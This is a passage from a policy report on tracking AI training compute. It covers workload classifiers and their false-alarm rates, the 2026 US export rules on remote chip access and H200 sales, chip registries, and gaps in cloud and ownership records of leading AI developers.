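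Workload classification means inferring from outside whether a job is training, inference or something else. The simplest method is to look at what the customer rented. Tens of thousands of AI chips with very fast connections between them suggest large-scale training, especially if the customer keeps them for months. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to have other recognisable features, including fairly constant chip activity and regular patterns of communication between nodes.

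A provider could write rules based on these features or train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort jobs. The best-known evidence for classifiers comes from a research cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published records of 3,430 jobs from ten families of neural network. The records track seven measurements for each chip over time, such as memory use, temperature and power draw. The best classifier identified the network correctly 93% of the time from a minute of data taken from the middle of a job. It did worse on the first minute, perhaps because loading data looks much the same whatever the model.

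*An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) improved on this by summarising each job from beginning to end. Its best classifiers exceeded 95% accuracy, which Heim and colleagues cite as evidence that classification is feasible.

The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the labelled jobs were training jobs and the classifiers only had to identify which kind of network each one was training. It shows that hardware measurements carry a lot of information about a job, but not that a provider can use them to tell training from inference, let alone measure the size of a run.

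There are also several reasons to doubt that the accuracy would carry over to a frontier cluster:

- **The jobs were unusually uniform.** The researchers ran most of them themselves. Heim and colleagues point out that real customers use a much wider range of software, data and hardware.
- **The hardware was small and is now old.** The cluster had 448 V100 chips, two per node. The V100 is two generations older than the H100.
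- **Some classifiers overfitted,** meaning that they learned quirks of their examples that do not hold for new ones. Tang and colleagues found that one of theirs made almost no errors on its training examples but reached only 88% on new data.
- **The 95% test may have been too easy.** Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 separate records. Weiss and colleagues describe dividing the records into training and test sets, but do not mention keeping records from the same job together. If they did not, the classifier could have scored well partly by recognising jobs it had already learned.

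### Tests from 2026

Newer studies test whether training can be told apart from other work, which is the distinction regulators care about. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine standard readings once a second from 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip. Their classifier judged 30 seconds of data at a time and was 98.2% accurate. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. They used each run's data either to build the classifier or to test it, but not both, which avoids the possible flaw in the MIT test. Accuracy was above 99% on chip models that were absent from the classifier's examples.

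Training should use roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. After the network processes an example in training, the computer also has to calculate how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as many operations as the processing itself.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found a similar signal outside the chip. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on language models it had not been trained on. The step that updates the weights was particularly easy to recognise.

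These results are encouraging, but the largest machine in either study had eight chips, and the only evidence for a whole facility is simulated. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models the electricity use of a data centre where the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, a rhythm that shows up in the building's power consumption. The method detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, using five minutes of data from a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

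In the simulation, one large job accounted for 90% of the AI computing power. Training would presumably be harder to detect in a cloud data centre with many medium-sized customers. The method also detects the rhythm of the load rather than training itself, so any other load with a similar cycle can trigger it.

A provider can also check what a customer says it is doing against the current its GPUs draw. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of one H200 while it was idle or doing inference, then looked for anything that did not match. This method needs no examples of training. It flagged all the ordinary training in the test and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the reference recordings have to cover every kind of declared work. When they left out idle time, the monitor treated 99.97% of idle time as suspicious.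 A cloud provider would therefore need new recordings whenever a customer started a new kind of work. The test also used only one chip and a very small model.

Customers may also disguise their workloads, which makes classification harder.

Training and inference are becoming less distinct, even when no one disguises one as the other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules as models use more computing to produce each answer and fine-tuning becomes more powerful. Reinforcement learning already combines the two, since the model generates many answers and then learns from their scores. Providers would have to retest their classifiers regularly as training methods and chips change.

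### Why most alarms could be false

Because reportable runs are rare, most of the alarms from a classifier with 95% accuracy can be false. In an invented example, a provider handles 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are reportable, and its classifier is wrong 5% of the time for both kinds of job.

- Of the 20 reportable jobs, it flags 19 and misses one.
- Of the other 9,980 jobs, it wrongly flags 499.

The provider now has 518 alarms, and only 19 of them, or 3.7%, are correct. Twenty reportable jobs is also a high estimate for a threshold of 10^26, because BIS estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. With two reportable jobs instead of 20, about one alarm in 260 would be correct. Heim and colleagues thought a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, because a false report to a regulator could have serious consequences for the customer.

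The newer classifiers have the same problem. About 62% of the runs in Rahman and Tajdari's data were training, so most of the alarms were bound to be correct. Their 3.06% false-alarm rate applies to each 30-second window, not to a whole job. A chip that ran only inference for a day would produce 2,880 windows, and the classifier would wrongly flag about 88 of them at that rate.

Waiting for several suspicious windows before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, and Kimpson required three out of five. But if there were still one false alarm every 8.8 hours on each of 40,000 chips, a provider that counted every chip separately would get about 4,500 false alarms an hour. A sensible system would combine the signals from all the chips on a job. That should remove random errors, but it would not help with a type of job that consistently resembles training.

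The best remedy is to filter the jobs by billing records before running the classifier. Suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 jobs used enough chip-hours to reach the threshold, and that these include all 20 reportable ones. The classifier then runs on only 80 non-reportable jobs instead of 9,980. With the same 5% error rate, it correctly flags 19 jobs and wrongly flags four, few enough for the provider to investigate each by hand.

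Someone also has to decide how suspicious a job must look before it triggers an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms to catch every run, and a provider to prefer a higher threshold that doesn't bother legitimate customers. If a rule lets the provider set the threshold, the provider will probably miss more runs.

### The privacy objection

Cloud customers run confidential work on a provider's machines, and many will object if the provider studies their activity for a government. The provider may also be a competitor with its own AI models.

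The objection still partly holds when the records leave out code and data. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some hardware measurements could expose details of a customer's data. The MIT result supports the concern, because a classifier can identify the network from its power draw and memory use, and the customer may consider that information a trade secret. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a neural network's design and even its weights.

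Reports about foreign customers also raise a legal problem. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy. Heim and colleagues also mention that in 2022 the US government used surveillance powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Customers who fear such access may move to providers in other countries. One solution Heim and colleagues propose is for a US provider to report a customer in an allied country to that country's own government, which could then share some of the information.

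The main reply to the objection is that a first screen needs very little sensitive information. It could work like this:

1. The provider uses its existing bills to rule out every customer that could not have reached the threshold.
2. It verifies the identity of the few that remain and asks each one to declare what it is using the chips for.
3. It compares the declaration with the number of chips, the hours of use and basic power and network records.
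4. If they do not match, it asks the customer for an explanation, and it informs the regulator only if there are still reasonable grounds for suspicion.

This reply is convincing for bills, which providers already hold, and for declarations, which customers write themselves. It is less convincing for detailed chip measurements, particularly if a provider collects them from everyone and stores them for years. A rule could reduce the risk by allowing those measurements only for customers whose declarations are inconsistent, and by requiring the provider to delete the raw data once it has an answer. Heim and colleagues add that providers should state clearly in their terms of service what they collect and how they use it.

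What the screen can establish depends on what the customer declares. Suppose the customer with 40,000 chips says it is only answering users' requests. If all the nodes exchange data in a regular pattern for weeks while almost nothing enters or leaves the cluster, the provider has good reason to ask questions, even without opening any files. But if the customer declares four training runs in succession, the records are consistent with both that account and a single run above 10^26. To tell which is true, someone would have to examine the customer's training logs or use a technical proof such as confidential computing.

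## Trace chips through vendor and exporter records

A vendor's sales records don't cover what happens to chips after the sale, and export paperwork adds only the country the chips went to. When the buyer is a data centre that rents out its hardware, the user is a different company, which the vendor may not know about.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes chip exporters ask about the people who use their chips. As an interim final rule, it took effect on November 19, 2026, while the agency was still collecting comments. It is an export control aimed mainly at China, and its purpose is not to measure training. But it goes further than any other rule covered here in making sellers keep records on these users, so it is a good test of what a regulator can learn from such records.

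### Renting chips that a company may not buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies since October 2022. A year later, BIS extended the restriction to chips shipped to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. That text did not expressly mention renting, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), so Chinese companies that could not buy the chips appeared free to rent time on them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

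According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user.

An accurate export record from those years could show 5,000 chips going to a data centre operator in Malaysia but omit the name of the Chinese company that rented them, which was what the US government most wanted to know.

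### When a rental needs a licence

The November rule adds section 744.24 to the US export regulations. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, a restricted customer access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP values of the chips concerned. Export controls measure a chip's capacity by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

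For the H100, the conversion works like this:

- One chip has 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP.
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758, so the 759th chip crosses the trigger.
- At 34% utilisation, 759 chips perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days.

That is a fiftieth of a 10^26 FLOP training run and a fifth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. A customer with 759 H100s would need more than 12 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Faster chips reduce the number needed, and about 330 of NVIDIA's newer B200s, at roughly 36,000 TPP each, have the same total TPP as those 759 H100s.

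Multiplying by the bit length removes the ambiguity about number formats in Commerce's earlier thresholds. An H100's speed doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, but the bit length halves, so the result is still about 15,800.

The trigger also counts capacity across "linked data centres". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. A customer with 400 H100s at each of two linked sites has 800 chips in total, which is over the limit. The firm's description of the definition includes no minimum network speed, unlike the 2024 proposal for quarterly reports. A cloud company that runs many sites as a single service should probably assume they all count together.

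It is less clear whether an operator must add together the TPP available to separate customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same building, each has access to 7.9 million TPP, but together they have 15.8 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer in the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the total for each customer group. Until BIS clarifies the point, it is safer to record both each customer's total and the combined total.

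### Which customers are restricted

Law firms describe the restricted customers differently. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) refers to companies "ultimately owned by" a company headquartered in a listed country, while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer at one point refers to customers based in one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's own test is narrower. The customer or its ultimate parent company must be headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo. Katten counts 24 countries in that group, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

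Neither a customer's office address nor a minority shareholder therefore determines, on its own, whether a licence is required. The confusion probably comes from the rule's separate due diligence duty, which covers "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed places. A data centre has to find out about a 20% Chinese shareholder because that may lead to an ultimate parent in China.

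The rule also applies to computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company, directly or indirectly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that BIS, in the preamble explaining the rule, names three kinds of indirect customer: those that train models for a restricted company, those that take part in such training, and those that provide models to a restricted company. The table applies the test to customers that rent 1,000 H100s.

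| Customer | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company headquartered in Shenzhen | Yes | Its own headquarters |
| That company's subsidiary in Singapore | Yes | Its ultimate parent's headquarters |
| A Singapore company with a 20% Chinese shareholder and a parent in Singapore | Not for that reason | The stake is a matter for due diligence |
| A Malaysian company training a model for the Shenzhen company | Yes | The computing is "for" a restricted company |
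| The Beijing office of a company headquartered in the United States | Not under this test | The test is headquarters, not location |

The preamble's reference to providing models could apply very widely, because many AI companies sell access to their models to customers around the world. Read literally, it might cover a European firm that rents 1,000 H100s and has one Chinese business customer. It would help if BIS said how much of the capacity must serve the restricted company before a licence is necessary.

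### What the exporter must know and ask

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier has "knowledge" of at the time of the transaction. In export-control rules, this term includes awareness that something is highly probable. Commerce borrowed the term for its January 2024 cloud proposal. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) paraphrases it as "knowledge or reason to know".

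The November rule makes the standard tougher, so an exporter gains nothing by not asking about a foreign data centre's customer checks. If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information about them, that counts as a red flag. Unless the exporter resolves it before shipping, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use.

Together with the account in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the law firms' summaries give this sequence for a shipment to a foreign data centre:

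1. The exporter obtains information about the centre's KYC checks, including how it finds out whether persons in the listed countries own or control its customers. The exporter keeps this on file.
2. If the information is inadequate, the exporter gets more, applies for a licence or cancels the sale.
3. If it ships without a licence, it tells the recipient in writing that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's authorisation, and that the recipient must follow BIS's KYC guidance.
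4. If the centre later begins to serve a restricted customer above the trigger, it must get a licence itself. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, even if they stay in the same rack under the same owner.

BIS can also tell a company directly that a shipment carries an unacceptable risk. The company then needs a licence, regardless of what it knew before.

The resulting records are spread over several companies. The exporter's file describes how the data centre checks its customers but need not list them. The data centre has the customers' names and bills. If a customer trains models for somebody else, only that customer may have records of it, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle a data centre to ask for them. A US official tracing the users of chips in Malaysia might have to go through three companies' files, two of them held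 abroad.

The main sanction available against a foreign operator is the loss of future chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. This is a serious threat to an operator that plans to keep buying American hardware, but it matters much less to one that already has all the chips it wants.

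### Existing operators and recommender systems

Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days to get a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at February 17, 2027, and says an operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The firm also notes that the provision does not define "significant volume". The rule does not expressly tie the phrase to the 12 million TPP figure, though that would be a natural reading.

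During the 90 days, BIS will also receive information that it could not get from past export records. It will learn from operators' applications which data centres sell large amounts of computing to restricted companies. The applications will not cover operators that stop the service or ignore the deadline.

The rule exempts computing used exclusively for a commercial recommender system, such as software that picks products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. Suppliers that use the exemption must file with BIS and, according to Katten, report the customer, the aggregate TPP provided and the due diligence performed. Katten also found that the preamble contradicts the exemption by stating elsewhere that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days. A company should therefore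 confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

The filing gives BIS a customer's name and an amount of capacity, which is unusual for an exempt use. But the word "exclusively" will be hard to enforce. Large recommender systems are also neural networks that train on data-centre chips, and nobody has shown that a provider can reliably distinguish their training from a language model's on a large commercial cluster. For now, the exemption depends mostly on what the customer declares.

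### What reaches the government

The rule licenses access to computing capacity. It does not require anyone to report a training run, estimate the number of operations or say which model the chips worked on. Two customers paying for very different amounts of computing show how little the trigger has to do with training compute:

- A restricted company rents 700 H100s for three years. At 34% utilisation it performs 2.2 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the EU's threshold, without needing a licence.
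- Another rents 40,000 H100s for one day. It performs about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, a nineteenth as many, and its data centre needs a licence.

This is reasonable for an export control, since BIS wants to decide in advance who may use powerful hardware.

A less prominent part of the rule produces something closer to a running record of chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, provided that the exporter reports each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The National Law Review lists the contents of these reports:

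- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and stock number
- the TPP, the quantity and the date

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) includes the United Arab Emirates among the countries with a new requirement, but BIS's summary names only the other five. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule also restores older licence requirements for several country groups, which probably explains the difference.

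The American exemption is useful for compute reporting because it produces an outside record of chips that American companies use themselves. Suppose an American developer puts 38,000 H100s in its own building in Malaysia. BIS will receive monthly reports showing about 600 million TPP going to that company, enough for a 10^26 run in 90 days. If the same developer builds in Texas, the rule requires no such report. The fields listed for the reports also don't include serial numbers, so the reports would not identify an individual chip that turned up somewhere else.

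### The January 2026 rule on H200 exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already tied chip sales to customer checks in January, when it eased export controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the near-automatic refusal of licences to export the H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. BIS now considers these applications case by case if the chip is below 21,000 TPP and meets a limit on memory speed. In return, the exporter must provide a good deal of information, much of it from the buyer.

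The exporter submits a description of the know-your-customer (KYC) procedures that the receiving company will use to keep prohibited users, such as military ones, from accessing the chips remotely. It also lists any intended remote users that are located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or have an ultimate parent there. If the receiving company rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither that company nor its renters will transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission.

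The H200 rule therefore gives the government the names of many users before the chips leave the country. Under the November rule, those names can stay in a foreign data centre's files unless someone applies for a licence or claims the recommender exemption. BIS expected the H200 rule to add only about 100 applications a year, so it could realistically read each list of users.

However, the list covers only the intended users at the time of the application. The conditions do not require regular updates or a figure for how much computing each user consumes. Most of the information comes from the receiving company, which wants the sale to go through. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts by any method it considers appropriate, but it does not describe how it would check a customer list in China.

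An American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must test every shipment, usually by sampling, to confirm the chips' TPP and other specifications. Regulators can therefore trust the figure for peak speed, one of the four terms in the formula for training compute, but the tests don't show how the buyer will use that speed.

### Following a chip after delivery

A chip registry would extend the sales record to later owners. Sastry and colleagues discuss a version in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, so that a government could see how much computing capacity each company holds. BIS's monthly reports already contain many of the necessary fields, but only for some shipments to five countries. A registry would also need an identifier for each chip, a reporting requirement for resellers, and a way to record chips bought before it began.

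The registry would help compute reporting mainly by ruling companies out. A company with 5,000 registered H100s and no rented ones could perform at most about 7.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, even at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so it could not have completed a 10^26-operation run in that time. A company with 38,000 H100s could have done so at ordinary utilisation, but the registry would not show whether it had.

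Registry entries also become wrong if someone moves the chips without reporting it, and a location check can catch some of these cases. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip in southern China, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server. A slow answer proves little, since network congestion also causes delays.

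Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built location software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. An optional check helps honest operators prove where their hardware is, but a smuggler would presumably decline it.

Malaysia plans to collect different evidence. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The two figures are much more useful together. An H100 server with eight chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 38,000 H100s need nearly 50 megawatts before cooling. If a site has imported that many and draws only 10 megawatts, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else. Malaysian officials could notice this without seeing any customer's data, though they would not learn who the customers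 were.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, shows why users are harder to trace than chips. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of NVIDIA products, and that the Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. NVIDIA said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no reason to believe that anyone was diverting the chips.

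An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and NVIDIA's statement could be entirely correct and still leave open the question about Chinese users. Sales records can show how much Megaspeed bought, and a site visit can confirm that chips are still in the building. An investigator would need Megaspeed's customer and billing records to learn which companies rented the chips, and probably those companies' records to learn what they trained. If the November rule had been in force, NVIDIA and any other exporter would have had to ask about Megaspeed's customer checks before shipping. That would have produced useful records, although much of the information in them would have come from Megaspeed.

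### Industry's objections

The hardest duty for data centres and chip companies to meet will be knowing their customers' customers. Operators have to investigate ownership, what their customers do for other companies, and capacity across linked sites, and some have only 90 days. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says this may require changes to operators' contracts with their customers, those customers' contracts with their own customers, or both.

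Supporters can reply that the burden falls on few operators. A data centre with fewer than 759 H100s and no linked sites cannot cross the trigger, and a larger one can start with the customers that rent the most. Katten notes that projects in places such as Europe can keep buying American chips for ordinary customers. This reply works well for direct customers, whom a data centre already bills, but is much weaker for a reseller with hundreds of small accounts, because the data centre cannot easily check what the reseller tells it.

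Companies also dispute BIS's claim that its 2023 restriction already covered some rentals to Chinese companies, which many in the industry believed were legal. According to Katten, BIS's position is that the older control applies where a restricted company bought the capacity or was its exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of it. By that reading, a Chinese company that rented 1,200 of a data centre's 2,000 chips last year would already have been covered, while one that rented 800 would be covered only now. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable".

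BIS is encouraging companies to disclose possible past violations voluntarily, and it could learn a lot from these disclosures about who rented chips before 2026. The dispute may discourage companies from disclosing, because one that thinks it obeyed the law as BIS then explained it may hesitate to hand over evidence against itself. Katten recommends that companies talk to a lawyer before they do.

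The most serious objection is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may lack the authority to regulate chip rentals. The Export Control Reform Act lets it control exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and its earlier guidance treated computing capacity as a service outside those categories. WilmerHale says the new rule appears to expand BIS's authority under the act. BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", and the rule does formally regulate the movement of chips, not their rental. That defence is stronger for new shipments, whose export BIS plainly controls, than for hardware that a foreign company already owns and has not moved.

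The Remote Access Security Act would largely settle this by extending the export-control statute to access over a network. BIS had supported the bill, and WilmerHale says it apparently did so because it thought it needed the law changed. In mid-November, WilmerHale still described the bill as proposed. If it lapses with the current Congress, a challenge to BIS's control over rentals would be decided under the existing statute.

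## Find the training that third-party records miss

Cloud bills and export files exist because one company sold something to another. A developer that trains on its own chips makes no such transaction, and some transactions leave records too partial to show a whole training run. The gaps fall into four groups, according to why an adequate record is missing:

- **The developer owns the chips.** There is no customer, so nobody writes an invoice.
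- **The provider is the developer or its partner.** Usage records exist, but the company that keeps them shares the developer's interests.
- **The provider is abroad, resells, or leases out whole sites.** A record exists somewhere, but the regulator cannot get it, or it names the wrong company, or it says little about use.
- **The run is split.** Every provider's record is correct, and none shows the full size.

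In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. It converts chips of every make into "H100 equivalents" based on their speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
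| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Provider is a partner; several providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google | Provider is the same company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google | Provider is a partner; several providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta | Developer owns the chips |
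| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX | Developer owns the chips |

Invoices are a fully independent check only when a developer rents all its compute from unconnected providers, and none of the five developers did. Three of them mainly use their own or a parent company's hardware, and those three accounted for slightly more than half of the combined 6.1 million H100 equivalents.

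The estimates cover research, training and inference together, so they are much larger than any single run. But even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, could complete 10^26 operations in under six days if it put all its capacity into one run at 34% utilisation.

### Chips the developer owns

Take a developer that buys 20,000 H100s and runs them in its own building:

- At the dense 16-bit peak, the cluster can perform 20,000 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 2 × 10^19 operations per second.
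- That is a fifth of the 10^20 threshold above which Executive Order 14110 required cluster owners to report.
- At 34% utilisation, the cluster completes 10^26 operations in about 172 days.

The order's cluster threshold was too high to cover every owner who could reach its training threshold of 10^26 operations. At 34% utilisation, a cluster with a peak of exactly 10^20 operations per second reaches 10^26 operations in 34 days, so the cluster duty did not cover owners whose runs would take longer than that. At the same utilisation, 20,000 chips would need 172 days, which is slow, but at 50% they would need only 117.

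In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The cluster's 16-bit peak is 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, 1% below the threshold. Its 8-bit peak is nearly twice the threshold, so Meta's duty to report the cluster could have depended on which number format was used to measure it, which the order did not specify.

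Electricity use might not draw attention to the smaller cluster. At Epoch AI's figure of about 1.45 kilowatts per H100, which includes the rest of the server and some overhead, 20,000 chips draw about 29 megawatts. The largest training runs need well over 100 megawatts, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025).

Outsiders can tell little about how a company uses the chips it owns. Epoch AI estimates that Meta, for example, owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and had about 1.7 million running. Many of those were used for the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. Meta doesn't publish the split. Epoch AI puts the AI lab's share between 33% and 80%, and a regulator with perfect sales data would face much the same uncertainty.

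This gap could grow if more AI companies own their chips. Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of what they use. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes reports that both want to invest in their own hardware, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips in 2026. In the other direction, SpaceX has begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google, which produces invoices that SpaceX's own use of the same chips would not.

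A rule could require the owner to log how many chips each internal team used and for how long, as if the team were a paying customer. Someone would still need a way to check those logs. Heim and colleagues compare the problem to supervising corporations that run their own banks, and suggest prudential rules, whistleblower schemes or direct inspections.

According to Epoch AI, a data centre developer or outside investors co-own some of xAI's data centres, and Meta will have a similar arrangement at its planned Hyperion site. A co-owner should at least know what equipment the joint venture bought and when that equipment started working, which is a better record than a bill of sale. However, the co-owner may not know what the chips are training.

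### When the provider is the developer or its partner

Google has the metering and billing systems of a large cloud company, so records of DeepMind's use probably exist in some form, but Google produces them itself. Its finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to the cloud business in 2025 and half to other uses. DeepMind's work falls in both halves, because the cloud half also runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind accounted for 32% to 67% of Google's working AI chips. That uncertainty is the main reason DeepMind's range in the table above is so wide.

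OpenAI and Anthropic have outside providers, but some of them profit when the developer does well. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and until a renegotiation in April 2026 it passed 20% of that revenue to OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly paid cloud companies $360 million in 2025 as their share of sales made through their platforms. These revenue-sharing deals add to the investments that led Heim and colleagues to warn of incentives to collude.

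The partners' accounting also differs. Anthropic pays for the compute when a cloud company runs Anthropic's models for its own customers, but OpenAI did not pay when Microsoft ran OpenAI's models in the same way. A total based on cloud bills would therefore include this work for Anthropic and omit it for OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks that whether this work is counted could change its estimates by 10% to 25%. The work is inference, not training, so a regulator would have to separate the two before comparing the developers' bills.

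Other evidence can show whether a partner's figures are plausible. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity from the electrical power OpenAI disclosed and, separately, from its reported spending on cloud services. The two estimates for the end of 2025 were close, at 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100 equivalents, but those for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000. A regulator would waste a lot of time if it treated every gap as large as the 2024 one as a sign of fraud.

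Anthropic's figures differ by more. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity measured by power, but its cloud spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several innocent explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year. The power figure is also weak evidence because it comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors.

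A rule can make reporting more reliable by collecting records from companies with different interests. OpenAI now rents computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic added CoreWeave and SpaceX to its providers in 2026. SpaceX develops competing models, so it has little reason to help Anthropic hide a training run, although it would still want to keep a large customer. A regulator that can check some of a developer's bills against the records of a provider with weaker ties to that developer can better judge the rest.

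Heim and colleagues also propose stronger measures. Governments could require a minimum of independence between providers and their customers, make compliance a condition of an operating licence or of access to advanced chips, and use competition law to limit the partnerships with the strongest incentives to collude. Protecting whistleblowers is a much smaller step, but it may work particularly well here because a false invoice would probably require help from employees at both companies. Egan and Heim suggest paying whistleblowers, as governments do for tips about money laundering.

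### Resellers

Cloud companies rent compute from one another. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft rents some of its AI compute from "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, then rents that compute to its own customers. One neocloud, CoreWeave, earned 45% and 20% of its $2 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026 from its two largest customers, which Epoch AI considers almost certain to be Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, CoreWeave billed Microsoft for nearly half its revenue, no matter whose models the chips were training.

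In such a chain, the regulator won't see the developer's name if only CoreWeave reports, and may see the same chip-hours twice if CoreWeave and Microsoft both report. A rule can solve both problems by requiring each company to say whether it used the chips itself and, if not, to identify the next customer and the contract. Egan and Heim also propose that providers investigate subletting where relevant.

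Chip vendors may know more about these chains than their sales ledgers show. NVIDIA stated in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company" had generated a meaningful amount of NVIDIA's revenue by buying cloud services from NVIDIA's customers. Epoch AI thinks this company is very likely OpenAI. NVIDIA could evidently trace some demand past the direct buyer, but it didn't name the company or give an amount.

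### Foreign providers

A provider abroad may keep excellent records that the regulator has no power to request. Heim and colleagues point out that a data centre can be subject both to the laws of its owner's home country and to local laws that contradict them. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 because US investigators had trouble getting data that American companies stored overseas. Getting data from other countries' cloud companies is even harder.

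The amount of training in this gap is hard to estimate. Chinese companies can rent computing outside China, but Epoch AI's ownership data do not show which country chips are in and leave out smuggled chips. In 2023, Egan and Heim cited an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. American technology companies owned most of them, and only a minority contained AI chips.

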